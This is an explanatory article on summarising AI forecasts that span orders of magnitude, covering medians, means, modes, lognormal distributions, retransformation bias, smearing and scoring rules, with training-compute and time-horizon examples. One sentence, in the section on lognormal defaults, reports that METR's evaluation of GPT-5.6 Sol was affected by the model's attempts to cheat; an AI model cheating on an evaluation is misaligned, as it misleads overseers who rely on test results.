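# How to summarise AI forecasts that span orders of magnitude

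## What can stand for a forecast that spans orders of magnitude?

Many quantities that people forecast about AI have plausible values that differ by a factor of ten (an order of magnitude), a thousand or more. Examples include the computation used to train a model, the length of task a model can complete and the number of harmful incidents in a year. A forecaster may be unsure across several orders of magnitude, yet readers usually get a single number. The middle value, the average and the most likely value could each reasonably be that number. The three nearly agree when the uncertainty is narrow, but they can differ by a factor of thousands when it is wide.

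*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a typical example of such a wide range. It estimates how fast the algorithms behind AI models improve, measured by the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Its central estimate is that this computation falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

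The 1-to-50 range is wide because small differences in one parameter, k, change the estimate a lot. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one capability scale and assumed that a model's capability equals k times the logarithm of its training computation, plus a term b for the quality of its algorithms. If b grows by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that factor is about 6. They had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all from Meta's LLaMA line, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Those values differ by less than a factor of two, but because k is in an exponent, the yearly gains came out at 5, 4 and 20. The range runs from the lowest to the highest end of the three families' 95% intervals. Ho and colleagues distrust the family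 that gave 20 but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they estimated a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

### The terms

A forecast distribution shows how a forecaster spreads probability over the possible values, which a range like 1 to 50 leaves out. Suppose someone forecasts the time horizon of the best AI model at some future date. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The forecaster puts 40% on 10 hours and 20% each on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours.

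A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, and the median is the 50th percentile. Her median is 100 hours, with 40% of the probability below it and 40% above. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. Her mean is 2,224 hours, 2,000 of which come from the 20% probability she gives to 10,000 hours. The mode is the most likely value, here 10 hours. The exceedance probability is the chance that the outcome will be above a stated threshold, and hers for 1,000 hours is 20%.

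The geometric mean is the average taken on the log scale and converted back into ordinary units. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power you raise 10 to in order to get that number, so her four values have logarithms of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their probability-weighted average is 2.2, so her geometric mean is 10 to the power 2.2, or about 158 hours. Her forecast can therefore be summarised as 10, 100, 158 or 2,224 hours, depending on the method.

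The natural scale measures a quantity in its own units, so equal steps are equal amounts. On the log scale, equal steps are equal factors, so 1 to 10 is as far as 10 to 100. The sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress is a tenth of the way up its range on the natural scale but close to the middle on the log scale. Percentiles are the same whichever scale they are calculated on, but means and modes generally differ.

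A quantity that can take any value on a continuous range has a negligible probability of equalling any one value exactly. Statisticians therefore use probability density, the probability per unit of the scale, and define the mode as the value where the density is highest.

### Why errors multiply

Very wide uncertainty usually comes from multiplying uncertain quantities. Outsiders seldom know directly how much computation a training run used, so they multiply the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) worked in the other direction, estimating the size of the machines from known training runs. It assumed that the chips ran at 40% utilisation and used regression to estimate a run's length where developers had not stated it. If both inputs are off by a factor of two in the same direction,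 the answer is off by a factor of four.

Forecasts often multiply in further factors. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) noted that, for progress in general, gains in hardware and gains in algorithms multiply. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that training runs could last between two and nine months, and that a company could secure 10% to 40% of the available supply of chips, or of data-centre power for runs spread over several sites. These ranges span factors of only 4.5 and 4, but multiplied together they span a factor of 18.

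Errors that multiply produce lopsided distributions. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) simulated a thousand throws of four dice in *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for pharmacologists. The sums were distributed symmetrically, while the products clustered at low values with a long tail to the right. In their simplest example, chance either doubles or halves a value of 10. Doubling adds 10 and halving subtracts only 5, but the two changes are the same size on a log scale.

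Logarithms turn products into sums, and the central limit theorem says that the sum of many independent influences tends towards the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, under fairly broad conditions. The proof of the multiplicative version in the University of Texas at Austin's *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of lecture notes, is accordingly one line long: take logs and apply the usual theorem. A quantity whose logarithm follows the bell curve has a lognormal distribution. (The name misleads people. Lognormal values are not the logarithms of normal ones but the reverse, as Motulsky and colleagues warn.)

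Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, say that multiplicative causes of variation are in general much more important than additive ones. Forecasters have built this assumption into their tools. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, typing "1 to 50" produces a lognormal with 90% of its probability between those numbers. Its median is about 7, its mean about 14 and its mode about 1.7, though the user may not have thought about any of these. One commenter on *What is estimational programming*, a post about Squiggle, objected that a lognormal with known 5th and 95th percentiles is "quite a special case".

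A lognormal is a convenient default for a positive quantity that nobody knows well. Smith defends it for that purpose in *A Demonstration of the Lognormal Distribution*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, but grants that it does not apply universally. The lognormal gives zero probability to zero, which is wrong for incidents that may not happen at all. It is also symmetrical on the log scale, though real uncertainty need not be. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. With those attempts discarded, R&D World reported, the estimated time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is 160 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than 6 times the lower end. METR did not regard the figure as robust, so it is weak evidence about the model,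 but it does show that an honest interval can be asymmetrical even on the log scale.

### A running example

The running example is an invented forecast of the largest AI training run completed by the end of 2030, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The forecast is a lognormal distribution with a median of 1e29 FLOP (a 1 followed by 29 zeros) and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. About 68% of the probability therefore lies within a factor of ten of the median, between 1e28 and 1e30 FLOP.

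The example's median is plausible. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at around 2e25 FLOP and calculated that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing for 2030, would support training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030* reports the same analysis's headline result, that runs of up to 2e29 FLOP could be technically feasible by then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates current trends to models with 1,000 times the computation of the largest at the time of writing. The campus and 2e29 figures describe what is feasible, and *AI in 2030* assumes that trends hold, so none of these sources gives a forecast distribution. The example's spread is an assumption, chosen partly to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

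Two numbers fix a lognormal: μ, the mean of the quantity's natural logarithm, and σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. Natural logarithms use the number e as their base instead of 10, so one order of magnitude makes σ equal to 2.303 here, and μ is 66.8. The rest follows by formula:

- median = exp(μ) = 1e29 FLOP, and the geometric mean is the same
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 1.4e30 FLOP
- mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 5e26 FLOP
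- 5th and 95th percentiles = exp(μ − 1.645σ) and exp(μ + 1.645σ) = 2.3e27 and 4.4e30 FLOP

The last line gives the forecaster's 90% interval. Its ends are the median divided by 44 and the median multiplied by 44.

The mean is 14 times the median and seven times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible. The forecaster gives only a one-in-eight chance to a run larger than her mean. The mode is 1/200 of the median and falls below the 90% interval, and she gives only about a 1% chance to a run smaller than this "most likely" size. The mode is this low because density on the FLOP scale is probability per FLOP, and the probability of small runs is spread over comparatively few FLOP.

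How far the three numbers drift apart depends on the spread alone:

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Ends of the 90% interval: median divided or multiplied by | Mean is above the median by a factor of | Mode is below the median by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 44 | 14 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,950 | 40,000 | 1.6 billion |

Because the formulas use σ squared, doubling the spread raises the ratio of the mean to the median to its fourth power. At a spread of half an order of magnitude, roughly what entering "1 to 50" in Squiggle implies, confusing the mean with the median produces an error of a factor of two, which many readers would forgive. At two orders of magnitude, the mean is far above anything the forecaster expects to see.

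The mean also depends heavily on the part of the distribution the forecaster knows least about. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how the time spent moving data within and between chips constrains a three-month training run. They concluded that, with technology like today's, runs above about 1e31 FLOP are infeasible even at low utilisation. The lognormal in the example puts 2.3% of its probability above that limit. If the forecaster accepts the limit, removes that tail and rescales the rest of the distribution, her median barely changes, from 1e29 to 9.4e28, but her mean falls from 1.4e30 to 5.5e29. More than 60% of the original mean came from runs that may be physically infeasible.

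Engineers who estimate failure rates have had the same problem with much narrower distributions. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a paper on aerospace risk, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring start with a contractor's report that gives a single figure, 50 failures per million hours, and no distribution. They fit lognormals whose 95th percentile is nine times the median, a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the 50 is a mean, the median is 20. If it is a median, the mean is 122. If it is a mode, the median is 298 and the mean 727. In a hypothetical choice between a proven design and a new one with built-in redundancy, which design appeared safer depended on the reading the analyst chose. Britton and colleagues recommend treating such a figure as the median by default, though they concede that the choice is subjective.

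The training-run forecaster could likewise publish 5e26, 1e29 or 1.4e30 FLOP, and each would correctly summarise the same beliefs. A reader given only one of these numbers, without a label, can't tell which of the three summaries it is or work out the other two.

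## Can a best guess chosen on one scale be restated on another?

That depends on whether the guess is a median or a mean. If the training-run forecaster's 1e29 FLOP is a median, she can restate it as 29 on the base-10 log scale, where 29 is also the median. She can't convert her mean of 1.4e30 FLOP this way, because its logarithm is 30.15, while the mean of the logarithm is 29. Forecasters often fit a model to logarithms and publish in ordinary units, or estimate a doubling time and quote yearly growth. These conversions can turn one kind of summary into another without anyone noticing.

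A summary carries over to a new scale if converting it gives the same result as converting the whole forecast and then summarising it. Statisticians call this property equivariance or, often, loosely, invariance. The most important changes of scale are monotone transformations, which either preserve the order of values, as taking logarithms does, or reverse it, as taking reciprocals does.

### Percentiles and exceedance probabilities

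A percentile chosen on one scale can be restated on another. To prove this, let X be the uncertain quantity, x its pth percentile, and g a change of scale that always maps larger values to larger numbers.

- g(X) is at most g(x) exactly when X is at most x, because g keeps the order.
- Both events therefore have probability p%, so g(x) is the pth percentile of g(X).

The proof uses only the order of the values, not the distances between them. As *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019) points out, a median therefore makes sense for any data with a complete ordering, even data that are not numbers.

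For the same reason, the probability of exceeding a threshold is the same on both scales, as long as the threshold is converted. A training run is larger than 1e30 FLOP exactly when its base-10 logarithm is larger than 30. On the log scale, 30 is one standard deviation above the forecaster's median, and a normal distribution has 15.9% of its probability above that point, so she gives a 15.9% chance to a run above 1e30 FLOP.

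A decreasing change of scale turns the pth percentile into the (100 − p)th, so the 5th and 95th percentiles swap and the median stays the median. *Gompertz and logistic stochastic dynamics* (2020) proves this rule and the one for increasing changes.

Doubling times are a common example. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated how fast AI time horizons grow, after enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, it found a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year, so the estimate is equivalent to growth by a factor of 6.9 a year, with an interval from 4.8 to 10.6. The lower end of the first interval, 107 days, gives the upper end of the second, 10.6, because a shorter doubling time means faster growth.

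METR calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its data and re-estimating the trend each time. Each redraw gives a doubling time. Converting the doubling times to growth factors reverses their ranking, so the ends of the interval convert exactly. The converted interval still shows only how much the estimated trend could differ with another set of tasks, not whether the trend will continue.

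The midpoint of an interval can change when the interval is restated on another scale, because the conversion may not preserve relative distances. The midpoint between doubling times of 107 and 161 days is 134 days, which means growth of 6.6 times a year. Restated as yearly growth factors, the same interval runs from 4.8 to 10.6, and its midpoint is 7.7. Percentage comparisons change too. METR's older task suite had given a doubling time of 165 days, and METR described progress on the new estimate as 20% more rapid. The 20% is the reduction in doubling time. The number of doublings in a year rises by 26%, and the yearly growth factor rises by about 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9.

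### Why means do not carry over

Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to runs of 1e28 and 1e30 FLOP. The base-10 logarithms are 28 and 30, and their mean, 29, converts back to 1e29 FLOP. The mean of the two runs in FLOP is 5.05e29, about five times as much. The two runs are equally far from 1e29 on the log scale, but in FLOP the larger run is 100 times the smaller and accounts for nearly all of the mean.

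Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, gives the direction of the gap for every distribution. It concerns convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards, as the exponential function's does. If g is convex, the mean of g(Y) is at least as large as g applied to the mean of Y. To prove it, call the mean m and draw a straight line that touches the graph of g at m. The graph never falls below this line, so for every value y

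g(y) ≥ g(m) + s(y − m),

where s is the slope of the line. Now average both sides over the distribution. The differences y − m average to zero, which leaves the mean of g(Y) on the left and g(m) on the right. The two sides are equal only if g is a straight line over the range of possible values or if there is no uncertainty.

If a forecaster takes the mean of the natural logarithms, converts it to ordinary units with the exponential function, and reports the result as the mean, her figure will always be too low. For the training run, she gets 1e29 instead of 1.4e30.

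The number she gets is still a correct summary, because it is the geometric mean. Averaging on some scale g and then converting back gives what mathematicians call a quasi-arithmetic mean, and each choice of g gives a different one. The time-horizon forecaster has an ordinary mean of 2,224 hours and a geometric mean of 158. If she thought in tasks per hour instead of hours per task, she might average the reciprocals, and converting back would give the harmonic mean, 24 hours. "The average forecast" is therefore incomplete until she names the scale on which she took the average. (The base of the logarithm makes no difference, since changing it only multiplies every logarithm by the same number.)

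Forecasting manuals often call the converted number a median. A monotone transformation turns a median into a median, but many models predict the mean of the logarithm. *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) explains that the forecast must be symmetrical on the transformed scale for that mean to convert to a median. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, omits this condition and says only that the transformation is monotone. The training-run forecast is symmetrical on the log scale, so its geometric mean and median are both 1e29. The time-horizon forecast is not, and its geometric mean of 158 hours is well above its median of 100.

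### Recovering the mean

Statisticians call the shortfall retransformation bias. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) shows it in working models whose errors averaged close to zero in log units. When the researchers exponentiated the same output, the forecasts were too low. Health economists have worked on the problem for decades because they often model the logarithm of a patient's cost but want the mean cost. *Evaluating the administration costs of biologic drugs* explains that converting these predictions back from logarithms gives the geometric mean, which is often close to the median.

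*Statistical models for the analysis of skewed healthcare cost data* gives the correction as a factor of exp(σ²/2) when the logarithm follows a normal distribution. Here σ is the spread of the model's errors. For the training run, this is the factor of 14 between the median and the mean.

The correction factor is very sensitive to σ. With a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude instead of 1, the factor is 5.5, and with 1.2 it is 45. Few forecasters could justify their estimate of σ to within 20%, yet an error of that size changes the mean by a factor of about three in either direction.

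*The forecast mean after back-transformation* gives an approximation that also works for other transformations. If f converts a value back to ordinary units, the mean is roughly f(μ) + ½σ²f″(μ), where f″ measures how sharply f curves. For logarithms, this multiplies f(μ) by 1 + σ²/2. When the spread is half an order of magnitude, that factor is 1.7 and the true one is 1.9, which is tolerable. At one order of magnitude it is 3.7 instead of 14, and at two it is 12 instead of 40,000. The approximation keeps only the first few terms of a series, and the terms it drops become the largest as the spread grows.

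The lognormal correction also depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the forecaster allows for surprises by replacing the bell curve on the log scale with a Student's t distribution, a common choice with thicker tails. Her median stays at 1e29, but her mean in FLOP becomes infinite, because the probability of very large values now falls too slowly to offset their size.

Duan (1983) proposed an estimator that needs no assumption of a bell curve, the smearing estimator. It replaces the assumed distribution with the errors the model has actually made:

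1. Fit a model to the logarithms of past outcomes.
2. For each past outcome, subtract the predicted logarithm from the actual one. The difference is the residual.
3. Exponentiate each residual, which turns it into the factor by which the outcome exceeded or fell short of the converted prediction.
4. Average these factors.
5. Exponentiate the new prediction and multiply it by that average.

For transformations other than logarithms, there may be no single factor to multiply by. The general method, which R Documentation's *transace* describes for the statistics software R, is to add each residual to the prediction on the transformed scale, convert each sum back to the original scale, and average the results. With logarithms, this gives the same answer as multiplying by a single factor.

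Duan called smearing a "low-premium insurance policy" against wrong assumptions about the distribution. In his example, which predicted medical expenditures, it could do better than estimates that assumed a particular distribution, even when that assumption was nearly true. The blog Healthcare Economist shows the size of the correction using made-up Medicare figures. Average spending was $6,516. Simple conversion gave $4,853, which was 26% too low, while smearing gave $6,725, which was 3% too high.

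Forecasts that span orders of magnitude are much harder to convert. Say the training-run forecaster has made five comparable forecasts, and the outcomes were 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2 and 10 times her converted predictions. The average factor is 2.9, so her estimated mean is 2.9e29 FLOP. The outcome that was ten times her prediction accounts for 69% of that average. A sixth outcome 100 times her prediction would raise the factor to 19, even if she left her current prediction unchanged.

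Adding data improves the estimate only slowly, because most of the lognormal's mean comes from the top 2.3% of the distribution. A sample of 30 past errors has an even chance of containing none from that top 2.3%, and such samples give an average factor of about 5.5 instead of 14. If the true mean is infinite, smearing still returns a finite number, and nothing in the calculation reveals the problem.

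Smearing also assumes that errors have the same spread on the log scale for every prediction. AI forecasts rarely meet this condition, because errors tend to grow with the forecast horizon. If errors are lognormal, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude at one year and a full order at five years, the correct factors are 1.9 and 14, and pooling the errors would give neither. *A quasi‐Monte‐Carlo comparison of parametric and semiparametric regression methods* notes that analysts who model a transformed outcome must assume something about how the spread varies before converting predictions back. *Random intercept and linear mixed models including heteroscedasticity in a logarithmic scale* calculates a separate smearing factor for each group of observations. That is sensible with thousands of patients, but a forecaster with only two or three past errors at each horizon would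 have too few for a reliable average.

*Estimating the economic burden of invasive non-typhoidal Salmonella infections* describes generalised linear models, which can avoid the conversion by modelling the logarithm of the mean instead of the mean of the logarithm. Exponentiating then gives the mean directly. These models still need data on rare, very large values, and when data are sparse, their estimates of the mean are as uncertain as those from smearing.

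*Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* warns that comparing means on a transformed scale does not directly show how the means compare on the original one. If a second forecaster's distribution is lognormal, with a median of 3e29 FLOP and a spread of half an order of magnitude, her mean logarithm is higher than the first forecaster's, but her mean run is lower, at 5.8e29 FLOP against 1.4e30.

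### Why the most likely value moves

The mode of the training-run forecast is 1e29 on the log scale and 5e26 on the FLOP scale. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) notes that most-likely-value estimates of continuous quantities generally do not carry over from one scale to another, even when the conversion is smooth and one-to-one.

The peak of a forecast can move when the scale changes because density is probability per unit of the scale. Near x FLOP, a small step h on the natural-log scale covers about x × h FLOP, so it covers more FLOP when x is larger. If the density on the log scale is f(ln x), the density per FLOP is f(ln x)/x. The change-of-variables factor, 1/x, raises the density of small runs relative to large ones.

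The forecaster's density on the log scale is 14 times lower at 5e26 FLOP than at 1e29. But a step on that scale covers 200 times fewer FLOP at 5e26, so her density per FLOP is about 14 times higher there (200/14). For any lognormal variable x, the logarithm of f(y), the density of y = ln x, is a constant minus (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Dividing f(y) by x gives the density per unit of x and subtracts y from the logarithm. The result is highest at y = μ − σ², so the mode of x is exp(μ − σ²).

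That mode is at about her 1st percentile, and it changes if she uses a different scale, even though her beliefs stay the same. For example, she could measure a run by how many runs of that size a fixed amount of computation would allow, which is a reciprocal scale. The peak on that scale corresponds to 2e31 FLOP, which is at about her 99th percentile.

A forecast over separate values avoids the problem because each value has its own probability and no density is involved. The time-horizon forecaster's most likely value is 10 hours on any scale, and the most likely number of incidents in a year also stays the same. Grouping values into bins brings the problem back. If a survey offers bins one order of magnitude wide, the training-run forecaster puts 34% in each of the two bins that meet at 1e29 FLOP. If every bin is 1e29 FLOP wide, she puts 50% in the lowest one.

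*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) proposes a mode that can be restated on another scale. It uses Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of distances on curved surfaces, to define density relative to a measure of distance that does not depend on the coordinates. A forecast of training computation does not come with such a measure, so the forecaster has to choose one. That amounts to choosing a scale, since she will get 1e29 FLOP if she treats equal factors as equal distances and 5e26 if she treats equal differences in FLOP as equal distances.

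Vehtari (2021), in *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions*, examines estimates of statistical parameters that are designed to carry over from one scale to another. They are chosen by penalising the difference between the probability distributions that two parameter values describe, regardless of the scale used to express those values. For the standard deviation in an example with 25 observations, Vehtari got 1.171, 1.099 and 1.133 from three such penalties. All three estimates carry over, so a forecaster would need another reason to choose which one to publish.

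### Two kinds of interval

A 90% interval can also change with the scale. An equal-tailed interval leaves 5% of the probability below it and 5% above, so its ends are percentiles and can be converted directly to another scale. A highest-density interval contains the values with the highest density, and it changes with the scale as the mode does.

For the training run, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 2.3e27 to 4.4e30 FLOP. The highest-density interval on the log scale is the same, because the bell curve is symmetrical. On the FLOP scale, the highest-density interval runs from 1.3e23 to 1.9e30 FLOP. This is the shortest 90% interval in FLOP, less than half as long as the equal-tailed one, but on the log scale it is more than twice as long. Its lower end is about 1/150 of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training computation. GPT-4 already exists, so the interval includes sizes that the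 largest run of the decade cannot have.

Converting the ends of any interval to another scale preserves the probability inside it. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* makes this point and adds that equal-density and shortest intervals depend on the scale. In FLOP, the interval from 2.3e27 to 4.4e30 still contains 90% of the probability, but it may no longer contain the values with the highest probability density.

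Vehtari notes that equal-tailed intervals make little sense when the density peaks at the edge of the possible range or is very low in the middle. If a forecaster thinks that a treaty will either hold training runs near 1e27 FLOP or fail and allow runs near 1e31, her equal-tailed interval will include all the values in between, which she doesn't expect. A highest-density region could leave those values out, since it can consist of two separate pieces. She would do better to publish the two scenarios with a probability for each.

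Standard deviations convert between scales less well than either kind of interval. The training-run forecast has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude on the log scale and 2e31 FLOP on the natural scale, which is 14 times the mean. Writing the forecast as "1.4e30 plus or minus 2e31" would suggest that a run could use a negative amount of computation.

### Limits and harmless changes

The proof for percentiles requires a change of scale that preserves order. Suppose the forecaster wants to know how many orders of magnitude the outcome will be from 1e29 FLOP, whether above or below. Runs of 1e28 and 1e30 FLOP both get the number 1, so this change of scale doesn't preserve their order. Her median run is 1e29 FLOP, which is at distance zero, but her median distance is 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.7.

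Jumps in the transformation cause a smaller problem. Statisticians often define the pth percentile as the smallest value with at least p% of the probability at or below it. Hosseini (2010), in *Quantiles Equivariance*, shows that such percentiles may not carry over, even when the transformation is strictly increasing. His example spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1 and adds 5 to every value of 0.5 or more. The old median, 0.5, becomes 5.5, but the smallest value with half the probability at or below it is still 0.5. Hosseini also proves that no probability lies between the two candidates in such cases, so either one splits the distribution in half. Logarithms and powers avoid the problem because they have no jumps.

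Ties matter more in practice. If a questionnaire groups all runs above 1e30 FLOP into one top band, the forecaster's 90th and 95th percentiles both fall in that band, and nobody can recover them from her answer. Ties within a forecast also make wording important. The time-horizon forecaster gives 20% to more than 1,000 hours and 40% to at least 1,000 hours, and both figures carry over only if the writer preserves the distinction between "more than" and "at least".

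Some forecasts include a range with no probability in it. If a forecaster gives equal chances to 10 hours and 1,000 hours, any number between them is a median. The usual convention takes the midpoint, which is 505 hours on the natural scale and 100 on the log scale. The same thing happens with an even number of data points. In an example from Hosseini, two students find the median of ten earthquakes, one from the shaking amplitudes and the other from their logarithms, the magnitudes. Their medians, both expressed as amplitudes, are 179,352 and 178,692. These differ by only 0.4% because the two middle earthquakes were similar in size. When the middle values are far apart, a writer can report both or say which scale the midpoint was taken on.

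Zero has no logarithm. *Transformations and adjustments*, a section of a forecasting textbook, says that analysts must add a constant to all values before transforming data that contain zeros or negative numbers. Adding a constant keeps the values in order, so percentiles are the same after converting back, but an average taken on the log scale and converted back depends on the constant. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of no incidents and a 60% chance of 1,000. If she adds 1 before taking logarithms, averages, converts back and subtracts the 1, she gets 62 incidents. With a constant of 0.01 she gets 10, while her median is 1,000 in both cases.

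A best guess can safely be restated in a different unit. Converting hours to minutes multiplies every value by 60, along with the mean, median, mode, geometric mean and standard deviation. On a log scale, the conversion only adds a constant to each value. Switching between natural and base-10 logarithms is also a change of unit, because it multiplies every logarithm by the same constant. The table therefore covers only changes of scale that change the relative distances between values, such as taking logarithms or converting a doubling time to yearly growth.

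| Summary | Carries over? | What else one must know to convert it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Yes | Nothing, apart from the convention if there are two middle values |
| Other percentiles | Yes | Whether the change of scale reverses the order; if so, p becomes 100 − p |
| Exceedance probability | Yes, with the threshold converted | Whether the order reverses; if so, "above" becomes "below" |
| Equal-tailed interval | Yes | Whether the order reverses; if so, the ends change places |
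| Highest-density interval | No; the converted ends keep their probability only | The whole distribution |
| Mean | No | The spread and the shape, above all the tail |
| Mean of the logarithms | Becomes the geometric mean in ordinary units | Nothing for the geometric mean; the spread and the tail for the ordinary mean |
| Mode of a continuous quantity | No | The density near every possible peak |
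| Mode of separate values, such as counts | Yes | Nothing, if different values stay different |
| Standard deviation | No | The whole distribution |

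## How does the scoring rule decide which number is best?

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. A forecaster's best number is the one with the lowest expected penalty, averaged over her own distribution, so changing the rule can change her best number even if her beliefs stay the same. For the training-run forecast, the best number ranges from 5e26 to 2e31 FLOP across common penalties.

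*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) argued that a request for someone's "best forecast" has no definite answer on its own. The person asking must either disclose the penalty in advance, so that the forecaster can work out which number minimises it, or name the summary they want, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, and use a penalty that rewards it. In practice, people often ask for a prediction and choose an error measure afterwards. Some forecasters will have sent means and others medians or modes, and the error measure will favour those who happened to send the summary it rewards.

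### An expert who lost to a pessimist

Gneiting demonstrated the problem by simulating 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. Each day's value was the square of a normally distributed number with a mean of zero and a variance that changed from day to day. The long-run average value was 1. Three imaginary forecasters predicted the next day's value. The statistician knew the variance, which is also the mean of the squared number, and forecast that. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05.

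| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by outcome | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician, giving the true mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, knowing the penalty | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three scores, the statistician won only on squared error. The pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error and beat her by a factor of 18 on percentage error. His margin on absolute error is tiny, but the pessimist ignores all the information and should not come close to the statistician, who knows how the values arise.

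The statistician correctly forecast the mean, but the penalty rewards forecasting the median. The square of a normal variable has a long right tail, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and her forecasts were too high for this penalty. In the last row, she knows the penalty and adapts to it, and nobody beats her in any column. She forecasts 0.455 times the variance for absolute error, 2.366 times the variance for error divided by forecast, and practically zero for percentage error.

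The simulation is artificial, but its penalties are commonly used. In the three most recent business surveys that Gneiting lists, from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error.

### Five penalties for one forecast

Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median. If a forecaster raises her number by a small step, her error grows by that step for every outcome below the forecast and shrinks by the same step for every outcome above it. Raising the number therefore lowers her expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. Under squared error, a step changes the error more for outcomes further from the forecast. The best forecast is the mean, where the effects of outcomes above and below it cancel.

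The table applies five penalties to the training-run forecast. In the table, x is the forecast, y is the outcome and abs() is the size of a number without its sign.

| Penalty | Formula | Summary it rewards | Best forecast (FLOP) | Percentile of her distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | Mean | 1.4e30 | 88th |
| Absolute error | abs(x − y) | Median | 1e29 | 50th |
| Squared error of the logarithm | (log x − log y)² | Geometric mean | 1e29 | 50th |
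| Absolute percentage error | abs(x − y)/y | Median after weighting by 1/y | 5e26 | 1st |
| Error relative to the forecast | abs(x − y)/x | Median after weighting by y | 2e31 | 99th |

The last two answers follow from a result of Gneiting's about a family of penalties, abs(1 − (y/x)^β). Setting β to −1 gives the percentage error, and setting it to 1 gives the error relative to the forecast. If the forecaster's density is f(y), her best forecast is what Gneiting calls the β-median, the median of a distribution whose density is proportional to y^β × f(y). For the training run, the derivation goes as follows:

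1. Rewrite the penalty as y^β × abs(x^(−β) − y^(−β)). The second factor is an absolute error on a transformed scale, which rewards the median. The first factor changes how much each outcome counts.
2. Let z be the natural logarithm of y. On the log scale, the forecaster's density is proportional to exp(−(z − μ)²/(2σ²)), and the weight y^β is exp(βz).
3. Multiply the two and complete the square. The product is proportional to exp(−(z − μ − βσ²)²/(2σ²)), which is the same bell curve shifted by βσ².
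4. The new median is therefore exp(μ + βσ²). This is 5e26 FLOP when β is −1 and 2e31 when β is 1.

The percentage-error answer is the same as the mode on the FLOP scale, because the weight 1/y is also the change-of-variables factor.

Percentage error favours such a low number because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of the outcome, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. The forecaster should expect an average error of about 1,390% if she gives her median and 98% if she gives 5e26 FLOP. A forecast of zero would score exactly 100%, only two points worse. Gneiting advises organisations to reconsider using percentage error, since it supports severe underforecasting.

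Some readers only want a forecast to be roughly right. Gneiting cites medical statisticians who counted a prediction of survival time as accurate if the patient lived between half and twice as long as predicted. Under that rule, the best forecast is the centre of the factor-of-four range that contains the most probability. For the training run, that forecast is 1e29 FLOP, which has a 24% chance of being right. If the rule instead allowed a small fixed number of FLOP either way, the best forecast would be close to 5e26.

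### Penalties that reward a percentile

A scoring function is consistent for a summary if, whatever the forecaster's distribution, giving that summary minimises her expected penalty. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Neither is the only one of its kind. Under mild conditions, every scoring function that is consistent for a percentile has the form

S(x, y) = (1(x ≥ y) − α)(g(x) − g(y)).

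Here α is the percentile as a fraction, 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if the forecast is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is any function that never decreases. If g is flat in places, other forecasts can tie for best. With α at 0.95 and g(x) = x, the penalty is 0.95 for each FLOP the forecast is too low and 0.05 for each FLOP it is too high. The forecaster therefore raises her number until only 5% of the probability lies above it.

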